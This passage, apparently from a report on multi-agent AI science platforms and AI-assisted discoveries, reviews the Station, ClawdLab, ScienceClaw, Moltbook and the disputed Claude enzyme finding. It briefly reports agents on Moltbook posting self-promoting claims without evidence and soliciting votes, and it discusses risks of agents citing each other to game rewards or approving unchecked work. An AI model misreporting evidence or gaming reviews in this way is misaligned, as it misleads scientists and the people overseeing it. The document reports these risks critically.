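The clearest cases of agent groups producing something new are in mathematics. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Chung, Du and Wesley, 2026) describes the Station, where agents choose their own directions, run experiments, work together and build a shared literature. There is no central coordinator, and the agents run on models from different families. The Station is in several respects what Fang wanted ClawInstitute to be.

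The researchers gave the agents 12 problems from an existing catalogue and two further case studies. The agents obtained new results on five problems. One concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions, where the balls are circles, and 12 in three dimensions. In most higher dimensions nobody knows the exact number. The Station's agents found new arrangements of 604 balls in 11 dimensions and explained how some of their constructions work.

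Such an arrangement is hard to find but easy to check. A computer only has to confirm that each ball touches the central one and that no two of the 604 overlap, which means checking 182,106 pairs. If the coordinates are exact, the check is exact too, so the result doesn't depend on convincing a reviewer, who might agree too easily.

In *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used another multi-agent system, Qiushi Engine, to make even more progress on this problem. It found larger arrangements than any previously known in 19 dimensions between 25 and 55. The constructions rest on several distinct mathematical ideas, so the agents did not just keep adjusting one arrangement.

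OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, published in September 2026, is a far deeper result. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Checking the proof can't settle who first had the idea, which is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

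A checker also certifies only the exact statement it is given. Torres describes an OpenAI preprint from November on the speed of matrix multiplication, whose theorem covers calculations that use division, while the computer-checked version does not. Mathematicians have long had ways to remove division from such calculations, so the gap may be easy to close, but a person or another agent still has to notice that the two statements differ.

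### Checking, stronger models or better direction

The mathematical agents had several advantages over the 936 agents, and no study has varied them one at a time. Easy and certain checking is the obvious candidate for what made the difference, and it explains very well why some groups catch errors and others don't. In the 936-agent study, reviewers built on the same kinds of models went from nearly useless to decisive when someone ran their objections as code.

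Checking is a weaker explanation for whether agents find new ideas. Most of the 936 agents' experiments could be rerun, yet the agents introduced few new concepts, possibly because a program could check whether their numbers were right but not whether the question was worth asking. In the kissing problem, mathematicians decided long ago that fitting in more balls would be interesting, and a computer can confirm that an arrangement is both correct and new by checking that it is valid and has more balls than the previous record.

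Stronger models must account for part of the difference, since a group can't use a mathematical idea that none of its members can understand. But it is unclear how much a group adds to a good model. Neither the Station's abstract nor the reports on the Navier–Stokes proof give a result for one agent with the same total computing. Ten thousand agents may have succeeded by exchanging ideas, or mainly because 10,000 attempts are more likely to succeed than one. Kim, Gu and colleagues' findings suggest that coordination helps less as models improve, though the problems they tested were much easier.

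Human direction seems to matter more than the word "autonomous" suggests. People chose the mathematical problems and knew what a solution would look like. The operators of the 936 agents gave them topics, which left the agents the harder task of finding good questions. Fang told John that agents still lack "taste" for this. The credit for negative results may also have made it safer to diagnose a problem than to attempt a solution, although the study didn't test this.

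The best evidence on direction comes from a later study of the Station. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the Station's agents research tasks without a clear score, and added a supervisor and regular periods of reflection to keep them exploring. The tasks came from three recent conference papers, and the agents were judged on how many of each paper's findings they rediscovered. On average, the Station's agents met 62.7% of the criteria for rediscovery. Two other agent systems, Codex Multiagent-v2 and AI Scientist-v2, met 15.4% and at most 20.6%, respectively.

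This suggests that agents can make progress without a conclusive check if something keeps them from stopping too early. The evidence is limited because it covers only three papers and the compared systems differ in more than their supervision. People had also chosen the questions, which came from the original papers. But on two further tasks without such a paper, some of the agents' findings closely matched discoveries that researchers reported after the models' training data ended, which makes those findings harder to explain as memory.

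A useful next experiment would give the same agents the same budget on two kinds of task, one with a reliable score and one without, and would vary the supervision and the mix of models separately. ClawInstitute could already run part of this experiment because its protein test has a score for every mutation in the data, which agents can use to settle arguments. Most biology research posts have no such score, so agents would still depend on each other's judgement for those.

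## How other research platforms for agents are designed

A research forum needs another way to separate good posts from bad ones when no score can settle an argument. Little is known about how ClawInstitute's public site does this. Its agents have tools to test claims and are supposed to revise their posts when other agents object. But no published rule sets a minimum standard of evidence, and it is unclear whether anyone can reject a post. It is also unclear how agents on the public site divide the work, although in the later local software from Gao and colleagues, agents form their own teams.

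Other groups opened research sites for agents in the same months and described their rules in more detail. The sites differ most in what an agent must attach to a post and who decides whether the post is good enough.

### What agents discuss without research rules

Moltbook, the general social network for agents, provides no scientific tools and does not require evidence. It gives a rough idea of what agents do with science when nobody organises the discussion.

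On 25 and 26 February 2026, Wieczorek searched Moltbook for nine words, including "science", "experiment" and "theory", and collected 357 posts and 2,526 replies. Wieczorek then used an algorithm, aided by a language model trained on scientific papers, to group passages with similar meanings. The first run put most passages into one topic, so Wieczorek ran the algorithm again on that topic alone. The two runs produced 60 topics, which Wieczorek sorted by hand into ten groups.

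The largest group, with 1,208 passages, was about the agents' own identity and consciousness. The next largest were technical discussion of how agents work (692) and philosophy (409), much of it about whether AI has a mind. Science and mathematics had only 144 passages, less than 5% of the total.

The identity group ranks first only because it includes 867 passages that the second run couldn't assign to any topic. These passages kept the label of the enormous first topic, "Persistence of AI agents' identity and memory". Without them, the group has 341 passages and falls to third place. About 70% of the remaining passages across all groups still belong to the four groups that are mainly about AI agents: identity, technical discussion, philosophy and the sociology of agents.

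Some Moltbook posts that looked like science were promotion. One agent claimed that profits from cryptocurrency trading were paying for trials of a cancer therapy, then asked readers to follow two accounts and vote for the post. Another announced that 34 scientists with PhDs had compared two AI answers to an ethics question and preferred the answer from the agent's own predecessor on all six measures. Moltbook didn't require the agent to attach the ratings. Other exchanges were closer to research. When one agent proposed that agents with library access fetch papers for the rest, another suggested that they first prove their access by fetching a few known papers.

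Wieczorek calculates that posts on science subjects drew more than twice as many comments as other posts. Posts on the sociology of agents, some written as ethnographic field notes, drew nearly four times as many. Philosophy was the only subject with a significant advantage in upvotes. Wieczorek concludes that purely scientific content was less well received, which is hard to reconcile with the comment counts. It seems more accurate to say that agents were willing to discuss science but seldom brought it up.

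The sample includes only 357 of almost 1.8 million posts, and the search words were broad. For instance, "paper" matched posts about "paper trading", practising trades with pretend money.

Agents that reply to each other can still fail to work together. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a study by Yee and Sharma in which Moltbook agents succeeded at only 6.7% of cooperative tasks. Neither study tested the same agents on a research site, so it is hard to know how much better they would have done with tools and rules.

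### Building on stored results: ScienceClaw × Infinite

ScienceClaw × Infinite comes from Markus Buehler's lab at MIT, which released its paper on the system on 15 March 2026, the day before the Zitnik Lab announced ClawInstitute. *Autonomous Agents Coordinating Distributed Discovery Through Emergent Artifact Exchange* (Wang, Marom and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two parts. ScienceClaw runs the agents and gives them more than 300 scientific tools, and Infinite is the site where they post.

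Anyone can add an agent, but the agent has to pass a test first. An agent that claims to design proteins, for example, must show that it can, perhaps by running a particular tool and returning the output in the right form. The test should keep out agents that can't use the tools, though it is a weak measure of scientific judgement.

Whenever an agent uses a tool, the system saves the result as a permanent record, which Wang and colleagues call an artifact. The record includes the type of result, a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change, and a list of the earlier results used to produce it. A reader who doubts a number in a post can follow these lists back to the tools that produced it. But the full data stay on the computer of the agent that made them, so rerunning an analysis may require the owner's help.

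The stored results also determine which agent does what, so nobody has to assign the work. An agent that lacks some information can publish a request for it, such as the structure of a mutant form of p53. A program ranks open requests higher if many agents share them, few have answered them or they have waited a long time. An agent with a suitable tool then answers. In a typical sequence, one agent reads the literature and asks for protein and chemical data, two others supply them, and a fourth combines all three sets of results. The combined record names every contributor.

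The agents wake every six hours. People can comment on an investigation or redirect it, and a redirected question goes to the top of the agent's list when it next wakes. Community votes give an agent "karma", which affects what it may do on the site. Wang and colleagues expect longer chains of evidence to earn more karma, which would encourage careful work. They give no data on this, and a long chain is still wrong if it starts from a bad input.

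Their main results are four case studies:

| Subject | Agents | Stored results | Results that combined several sources | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein design | 10 | 177 | 57 | A candidate peptide for a receptor common in certain tumours |
| Materials | 8 | 73 | 22 | Seven light, stiff and stable ceramics |
| Resonance | 13 | 159 | 19 | A simulated membrane modelled on insect wings |
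| Analogy | 9 | 52 | 25 | Shared rules for the growth of city streets and of crystal grains |

In the protein study, the agents started from a known peptide (a short chain of amino acids) and looked for mutations that might help it bind to the receptor. Some agents examined a known structure of the receptor, while others compared related peptides or scored mutations with ESM-2, a language model for proteins. One region was the most conserved across the related peptides, which suggests that changing it is risky.

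The agents' candidate scored better than the original on ESM-2, but in that same region it replaces a tryptophan that every related peptide listed in the paper has. ESM-2 scores how plausible a sequence looks, not how well it binds, so the change could easily make the peptide worse. The agents did notice a different problem, that the candidate is about 60% heavier than octreotide, an existing drug for the same receptor. Wang and colleagues didn't simulate binding, and they call the results hypothesis-generating.

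The materials study is easier to judge. The agents screened 212 ceramics for low density and high stiffness. Fourteen passed, and seven of those were also stable. The two best, boron carbide and boron suboxide, were well known as superhard materials. Finding them is a reassuring check on the agents' search, although a person could have applied the same limits to the database with a short script. Two of the other stable ceramics have hardly been studied, and the agents' own model predicted only a 38% and a 31% chance that they could be made.

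In the analogy study, the agents usefully criticised their own work. They found that simplified networks of concepts from the two fields had the same structure, but each network had only seven points. Critic agents then showed that the analogy no longer held if one central link was removed, and the study ended with a much more modest claim.

The system's main weakness is that nobody has tested its products in a laboratory or compared its groups of agents with a single agent that has the same tools. The chains of results were also short, averaging between 2.00 and 2.25 steps, so there is little evidence yet that agents build up long lines of work. People produced the reports and figures for the materials and resonance studies, so the system was less autonomous than the term "agent-generated" in some captions suggests.

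### Fixed roles and votes: ClawdLab

ClawdLab emphasises organisation more. Weidener and colleagues designed it partly because voting had failed on Moltbook. Agents and people propose questions on a public forum, and a "lab", a small group of agents with a shared research plan, can form around a popular question.

Each agent in a lab has one of five roles:

- The principal investigator plans the research and decides when to call a vote.
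- The scout reviews the literature.
- The research analyst runs analyses.
- The critic looks for faults in finished work.
- The synthesizer combines the results into a document.

The software enforces these roles, so a scout can't run an analysis even if it has the skills to. Only the principal investigator can do every kind of task. Weidener and colleagues also designed the platform so that each role can run on a different language model, which should reduce shared blind spots.

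When an agent finishes a task, the principal investigator is supposed to check the result with an outside tool. Any member can file a criticism, which the lab has to resolve before voting. At least half of the active members must then vote, with at least two votes for or against, and a strict majority decides. A whole line of research can end as proven, disproven, inconclusive or "pivoted" (the lab moved on to a different question), so negative results are recorded too.

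These rules make it harder for an owner to sway a lab's decisions by adding agents. An owner who adds nine scouts or analysts mostly gets more work done, because those agents can't call a vote. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest principal investigator could still accept work without evidence, but others could see this in the public log.

An honest principal investigator could also be wrong. Weidener and colleagues suggest that it might verify a protein structure by calling a structure-prediction service, but this only returns another prediction, which may share the original's errors. A formal proof checker, their example for mathematics, is far more conclusive. The strength of the evidence requirement therefore depends on the tools available in each field.

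The main published example is a lab that looked for errors in protein databases. The principal investigator ordered three literature reviews, then two more as the first results came in. A synthesizer later joined, found two accepted pieces of work and wrote a summary, all within five minutes and without human help.

This shows that agents can follow the procedure, but it hardly tests the safeguards. The published description mentions no critic. At one point the lab's page listed only the principal investigator and the scout. If they were the only members when the reviews were voted on, the two votes needed for each review must have come from the agent that wrote it and the agent that ordered it.

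When Weidener and colleagues wrote the paper in February 2026, only the development team's agents were using ClawdLab. The researchers had no long-term data and had not compared the platform with a single agent. They also developed the platform, which they list as a limitation.

### Open forums: Beach.science, Agent4Science and Aclawdemy

The same team built Beach.science as a looser companion to ClawdLab, on the theory that important collaborations often begin with chance meetings. Any agent can post an idea, and any other can pick it up. An agent may adopt a role template, such as one for analysing how peptides bind, but the template is only guidance.

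In early 2026 the site's front page showed 52 agents, 924 hypotheses and 2,206 comments, or about 18 hypotheses per agent and fewer than three comments per hypothesis. Agents evidently find it easy to propose hypotheses, but these figures don't show how many of them were tested.

Weidener and colleagues describe two interactions in detail, both of them prototypes. In one, an agent proposed and analysed a hypothesis with little human help. In the other, the agent chose its own tools and did the scientific reasoning, but its operator had to remind it to check intermediate results, tell it when to post and help it install software.

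Running agents costs money, so the Beach.science team plans to reward good contributions with computing credit. An agent that earned more than it spent could keep working indefinitely. Scores would depend on rigour and novelty, and also on how often other agents respond to or cite a contribution. One owner's agents could cite each other to collect the reward, so Beach.science may face the same problem Moltbook had with votes. The team hadn't introduced the rewards at the time of the paper.

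Agent4Science, from Chenhao Tan's lab at the University of Chicago, is a forum for discussing research papers. According to the UChicago Data Science Institute, people give their agents personalities and areas of expertise, and the agents share papers, review them in detail and debate them. The lab also offers Flamebird, open-source software for building agents and connecting them to the site. The platform is separate from a similarly named Stanford event, Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), where AI systems were both the main authors and the reviewers.

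People can watch the discussions on Agent4Science but can't post, according to Claw Times. It also cites a report in *Nature* that more than 150 agents had written roughly 40,000 comments, or around 270 per agent. Neither account gives a measure of the comments' quality. The institute expects agents to "rapidly learn from each other", but it offers no evidence that they do. The text-only referees in the 936-agent study objected to sound papers almost as often as to flawed ones, and the agents on Agent4Science may have the same weakness if they review papers only by reading them.

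Aclawdemy is closer to a journal. Its makers use ClawHub, a public directory of skills for OpenClaw, to invite agents to submit papers, review research and "build consensus". The ultimate goal is artificial general intelligence. Consensus is a risky standard for agents that may share a model or an owner. No known results have come from the site.

*Clarus* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a system meant to coordinate research agents at the scale of the web.

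### Finding people who want to take part

A research platform can easily add more agents, but it also needs people to supply questions, pay for computing and read the results. The developer of ClawReview, a small open-source platform, has been frank about how hard it is to find such people.

On ClawReview, agents publish papers and other agents review them. A paper is accepted once it has enough positive reviews, and people can highlight the papers they find most promising. The developer, a researcher, wanted to keep a public record of which research tasks agents can do, where they fail and whether new models do better, and didn't expect agents to make major discoveries. Almost nobody responded when the developer shared the project in several scientific and technical circles.

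The developer considers several explanations. Researchers may be too busy learning to use AI in their own work, or the site may be too demanding to join. Agents may still be too weak to be worth the effort. Scientists may also be uncomfortable watching a machine do parts of their job. The developer doesn't know which explanation is right, and asked for as little as one narrow research question, one review or a reason for not wanting to take part.

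The simplest explanation may be that most of the papers, in the developer's opinion, lacked novelty and scientific judgement. A busy scientist has little reason to read such work, especially when the only sign of quality is approval from other agents. The effort of running an agent probably also matters. Weidener and colleagues found that crashes, agents losing track of long tasks, security worries and running costs kept people away more than any lack of scientific tools did. They are building a hosting service to handle these problems.

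One developer's experience doesn't show how scientists in general feel, and 35 laboratories did take part in the 936-agent study. But a company and many universities backed that study. Attracting researchers may be much harder for a site that opens and relies on them to come on their own.

### The platforms compared

The table covers the rules that the platforms' developers and observers have described. "Unknown" means that no clear description has come to light.

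| Platform | Who may post | Evidence required | Who judges | How work is divided | What people control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawInstitute (public site) | Agents; rules for outsiders unknown | Unknown | Other agents | Unknown | The overall direction |
| ScienceClaw × Infinite | Agents that pass a test | A record of the tools and results used | Mainly agents, through votes and replies | Agents answer open requests | Agents' profiles; they can redirect research |
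| ClawdLab | Agents; people can suggest and discuss | Results checked with outside tools | The principal investigator, then a vote | Five fixed roles | Agents' set-up; they can't vote or change tasks |
| Beach.science | Any agent | No fixed standard | Other agents; scoring planned | Agents choose | Agents' set-up and guidance |
| Agent4Science | Agents | Unknown | Other agents | Unknown | Agents' personality and expertise |
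| Aclawdemy | Agents | Unknown | Agents, by consensus | Unknown | Unknown |
| ClawReview | Agents | Unknown | Agents, by positive reviews | Unknown | They can highlight papers |
| Moltbook | Agents, officially | None | Agents, by votes | No system | Agents' set-up and instructions |

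## What people and laboratories still have to do

In March 2026 ClawInstitute's founders told John that their agents could work around the clock but lacked "taste", an intuition for what makes a good scientific question. They also said the agents produced nothing useful if people left them to converse.

Fang and Gao were speaking from experience with their own agents, and models have improved greatly since. The claim about how long agents can work has held up well. In September, agents running on Claude searched a protein database for 21.5 hours without human input.

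The claim about taste is harder to judge, because choosing a question and choosing what to follow up are different skills. In the best-documented cases since March, people still chose the question. Google's ScientistTwo, for example, takes a research problem from a human expert, then by itself forms hypotheses, runs experiments and drafts a paper, as Torres (2026) explains in *No. 027*. AI reviewers scored its papers higher than human-written papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, though AI reviewers may favour AI work. Agents given a question have begun to show some judgement about which leads to pursue, and the September search is the best example. Both cases began with a task from a person, so neither tests what Fang said about agents left to converse.

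Agents also still fail at much of the ordinary work. Terminal-Bench Science, released in August 2026, is a set of 70 computing tasks that researchers took from their own projects. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, passed about 30% of them (Torres 2026, *No. 023*). Newer models may well do better.

### Why a biological claim is hard to settle

A computer can check a formal proof line by line, and AutoScientists could score a training script after five minutes of training. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and three colleagues, 2026) describes laboratory tests as "slow, costly, and partially informative". It contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a system can generate many candidates and check each one at almost no cost. Anthropic similarly said, when it reported Claude's protein designs, that most of the recent AI discoveries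 were in areas where checking is fairly fast.

Even quick tests in biology take time. In September 2026 Samuel Rodriques, of the research organisations Edison Scientific and FutureHouse, published 12 "Millennium Problems for biology". He included only problems whose answers a standard wet laboratory, one that handles cells and chemicals, could check within days to weeks. A laboratory that tested ten hypotheses at a time, with each batch taking two weeks, would need about three and a half years to test Beach.science's 924 hypotheses.

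The results are also noisy. Suppose agents propose 100 hypotheses, ten of them true, and a test gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones. The laboratory would get eight true positives and nine false ones, so a hypothesis that passes is slightly more likely to be false than true. Repeating the test on those 17 would leave about six true positives and one false one, but it would take another two weeks and reject some true hypotheses. This calculation assumes that the errors in the two rounds are independent, which they won't be if both use the same contaminated cells.

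A negative result can mean that the hypothesis is wrong or that the experiment didn't work. In Anthropic's protein-design project, two contract laboratories made Claude's designs and measured whether they bound to their targets. The project got results for 15 of its 16 targets. The other target, a protein, clumped together during the tests, and neither laboratory got a usable measurement for any of the 120 designs for it.

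A positive result often answers a narrower question than the one people care about. A drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may never reach a tumour in a patient, or may damage the liver. Finding out takes further experiments, each slower and more expensive than the last.

Good judgment about which ideas to test matters more in biology than in program search. Agents searching for programs can try thousands of poor ideas and keep the few that work, because each test takes almost no time or labor. A biology experiment can take two weeks and a technician's time, so someone has to decide which ideas to test, and a forum that produces more hypotheses makes that decision harder.

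### What the Zitnik Lab thinks is needed

In August, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues said that several AI scientists had produced findings that laboratories later confirmed. But they described the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal". To complete this loop, AI scientists would have to reason about problems over days to months and have their hypotheses checked with software and in laboratories and clinics. They would also have to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

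The last requirement is very different from how an agent learns on ClawInstitute, where a reviewer can object to a post within half an hour. If a laboratory result arrives six weeks later, the agent will have gone through about 2,000 heartbeats and may have rewritten its instructions several times. It then has to work out which part of its old reasoning the result supports or undermines.

Fang, Zitnik and colleagues therefore want AI to keep a record that links each result to the hypothesis that led to it, and to keep reviewing old hypotheses as new results come in. Scientists would choose which experiments to pursue. This is a more specific version of the lab's position in March, when Fang said that humans set the direction.

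In a hypothetical case, an agent proposes in January that protein X helps tumour cells survive a drug. In March, a laboratory removes X from the cells, and the drug works no better than before. In May, an unrelated experiment shows that cells without X make far more of a similar protein, Y, which could have hidden the effect of removing X. If the record links the March result to the January hypothesis and includes the cells and dose used, an agent can see that the question is open again and suggest removing both proteins. With only the note "X: no effect", the agent would probably miss this.

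The record would also help readers judge the anecdotes. One confirmed hypothesis is impressive if the agents had two tested, but much less so if they had 200 tested, and readers can't tell which without a list of the failures. AutoScientists' experiment log and ScienceClaw's chains of stored results already provide such a record for computer experiments. A laboratory record would be harder to keep because people would have to enter details that software doesn't capture, such as which batch of cells they used.

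In March, Fang and Gao were still exploring how to test the hypotheses of ClawInstitute's agents in real laboratories, and the only test John reports used existing data. If a laboratory has since tested one of these hypotheses, the result would be more informative about the platform than the agents' posts.

### Agents that operate laboratory equipment

Other groups have gone further in connecting agents to laboratories. On 27 August 2026, the day before the Zitnik Lab's paper appeared, Samuel Schmidgall, Tao Tu and colleagues at Google released *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*. The paper describes a new version of Co-Scientist, a team of agents that Google had presented in *Nature* in May and that runs on its Gemini models. The new version ran complete research cycles in three scientific fields, in which its agents physically operated laboratory equipment,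 according to Torres.

Agents can work at any hour, but this helps little if an agent has to wait for a person to read its proposal, find time for the experiment and type in the results. Closing the cycle removes this delay because the agent can start the next measurement itself.

However, the finding Torres singles out came from computing. The agents discovered a new way to use extra computation while a model is answering a question, and the resulting system beat six leading models on HealthBench, a test of how well AI answers health questions. The gain has practical value if it carries over to real conversations. But HealthBench can be scored without laboratory work, so the result belongs with the fields where results can be checked quickly and agents were already doing well. HealthBench also doesn't measure whether patients who follow the system's advice get better.

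An ordinary self-driving laboratory can carry out only the procedures that engineers built it for. A new kind of experiment requires weeks of rebuilding and programming, or at least a lot of manual work. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that starts from a high-level scientific goal, then designs, configures and operates its own equipment. They tested it by making quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size.

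That experiment suits automation well, because an instrument can measure the colour of a liquid in moments. Living cells grow slowly and vary from batch to batch, so success with quantum dots is only modest evidence that the approach would work in most of biology. Still, the work changes what the founders' March position, that humans set the direction, means in practice. At the time, humans also had to build and run the apparatus. Bai and colleagues want researchers to have to set only the direction.

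People first have to check whether the research question is right and whether there are other explanations, because a working machine can't check this. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a system may follow its protocol, make a valid measurement and draw a consistent conclusion, yet "still ask the wrong research question" or miss another explanation. The survey also cites a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* in which models that answered scientific questions well were not reliably competent in the laboratory. Before trusting an automated laboratory, a group therefore has to test the agent's knowledge, its handling of equipment and its choice of experiments separately.

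### The enzyme system that Claude agents found

The September search led to the most disputed case so far. Its results are in Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) and an accompanying preprint. The agents were looking for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend against viruses.

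*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gives the clearest account of the search. Anthropic's scientists wrote one research brief and gave agents running on Claude Mythos 5 a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. Over 949 sessions, they collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and filed 19 reports for people to read.

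An agent made the finding outside the main line of work. It was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before writing its report, it worked out how many repeats there were, checked them against systems that biologists already knew and looked for earlier papers. The system, which Anthropic calls ART, has an enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, has a similar array, which stores the guides that direct it to the DNA it cuts.

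Nobody had told the agent to look for repeats, so this is fairly good evidence that agents can recognise a promising oddity. But people wrote the brief and read the 19 reports, and presumably they also decided that this one deserved laboratory work. The division of labour was roughly this:

| Stage | Claude agents | Human scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Question | None | Wrote the brief |
| Search | Planned, ran and reviewed the tasks; wrote 19 reports | None for 21.5 hours |
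| Selection | Chose which leads to report | Reviewed the reports |
| Further analysis | Wrote and ran the code | Directed the work |
| Laboratory work | None | Did all of it |
| Authorship | None | Six authors, all at Anthropic |

The entries on further analysis and authorship come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), which compares Anthropic's announcement with its technical report. The announcement describes the scientists' involvement as only "the initial prompt and the lab work", which is accurate for the search but leaves out the later analysis, which the scientists directed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote more carefully that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude".

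In the laboratory, the scientists found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Published data from one virus also show these RNAs, which made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus would be unlikely to make so much of something useless. But the scientists haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does. The agents' part took less than a day, but the scientists were still working on the function when Anthropic announced the finding.

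#### Who found it first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told *The New York Times* that a team there had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team hadn't published its work, but it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that the main question for Mestre is whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or partly with the team's help.

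Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre later told CNN that the two results were "essentially the same finding", according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). But Mestre doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and admits having no proof that Claude drew on it. Mestre thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

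Most of these statements can be true together, because Anthropic's reply about priority concerns published work and Mestre's claim concerns unpublished work. If the Copenhagen drafts carry reliable dates, they could show who noticed the repeats first, but not whether Claude had learned from the drafts. An outsider could check that only by examining Anthropic's training data. Independent discovery is at least plausible, because anyone who reads the right stretch of DNA can see the repeats. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *Times*, "Many of us know about these systems."

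The case shows a gap in how agents check that an idea is new. The agent searched the literature, but a literature search cannot find a draft dissertation or something that specialists know but haven't written up. A ClawInstitute agent would have the same problem, while a human expert who goes to conferences might not. Mestre has stopped using Claude, and other scientists may keep their best ideas away from AI tools if they suspect the ideas could reach a competitor.

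#### Whether it was a discovery

The biologist Lucas Harrington argued in a widely shared post that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

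CRISPR's history supports both sides. Japanese researchers reported its repeats in 1987, and it took another 20 years to show by experiment that they help bacteria resist viruses. The first paper mattered because later researchers needed to know that the repeats existed. But if the repeats had turned out to do nothing, few people would now call them a discovery. It seems fair to say that Claude agents found an unusual, unpublished pattern, and to wait to call it a discovery until someone knows what ART does.

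*MIT Technology Review* makes another point that applies to ClawInstitute. Cutting 200,000 candidates down to a handful is useful scientific work, and a general-purpose model's ability to do it is notable. But when people argue about whether the AI made a discovery by itself, they can only call the result a breakthrough or a failure. Anthropic was more modest when the same laboratory later produced the first three-dimensional structure of a vault particle (a large hollow particle found in many cells) from cells without a nucleus, describing how Claude "helped at each step".

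### Who answers for a wrong post

If the enzyme preprint is wrong, readers can contact its six authors, who will have to correct it and may lose some of their reputation. A post on ClawInstitute may carry only an agent's name. The agent can publish a correction, but it has no career to damage and can't pay for the experiments that a laboratory wasted. People have to take responsibility for agents' posts, but the launch coverage of ClawInstitute includes no rule for deciding who is responsible.

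Responsibility for a wrong claim falls first on the person who runs the agent that made it, because that person picked the model, wrote the instructions and can stop the agent or correct its files. But the claim may have started with someone else's agent and lost its qualifications as others repeated it, so the owner of the last agent may not have been careless. The platform's operators are also partly responsible, because only they can require the saved records that would show where the error came in.

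A scientist who acts on a post also has a duty to check it, and the duty is greater when the next step is expensive or dangerous. An agent's proposal may be unsafe as well as wrong. Anthropic says that its biology laboratory doesn't handle pathogens that can infect humans and that human scientists do all the laboratory work. Amodei has said that Claude may one day run the equipment. As Bot Mutiny points out, Anthropic's announcement describes no outside oversight of the laboratory, such as a biosafety committee. Such oversight is more important when an agent can start an experiment, because there may be no technician to notice an unsafe step.

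Scientific publishing has begun to work out rules for AI, mostly for people who use it as an aid. Writing in *Nature* in August 2026, Xuegong Zhang argued that journals can't enforce a complete ban on AI in peer review and should support its use while keeping reviewers accountable. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, now requires its writers to disclose how and when they used AI, and which model. On a forum for agents, this kind of disclosure would add little, since readers already know that an AI wrote the posts. It would be more useful to disclose which people chose the question and checked the result, and whether anyone read the post before it appeared.

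Gao and colleagues warn that AutoScientists needs further safeguards before wider use, such as human approval for sensitive actions. This warning matters most for biomedical work, where a program that predicts disease well in one hospital's records may do badly on patients elsewhere. The noise-floor rule can't detect that the data represent the wrong patients.

Human approval also has to be practical. Twenty agents that each wake every half-hour run 960 sessions a day. Spending one minute on each would take a person 16 hours, which is too long for anyone to read carefully. A laboratory would do better to let agents read, argue and run ordinary computations freely, and to require a named person's approval before an agent orders materials, starts a physical experiment or sends a conclusion to a doctor.
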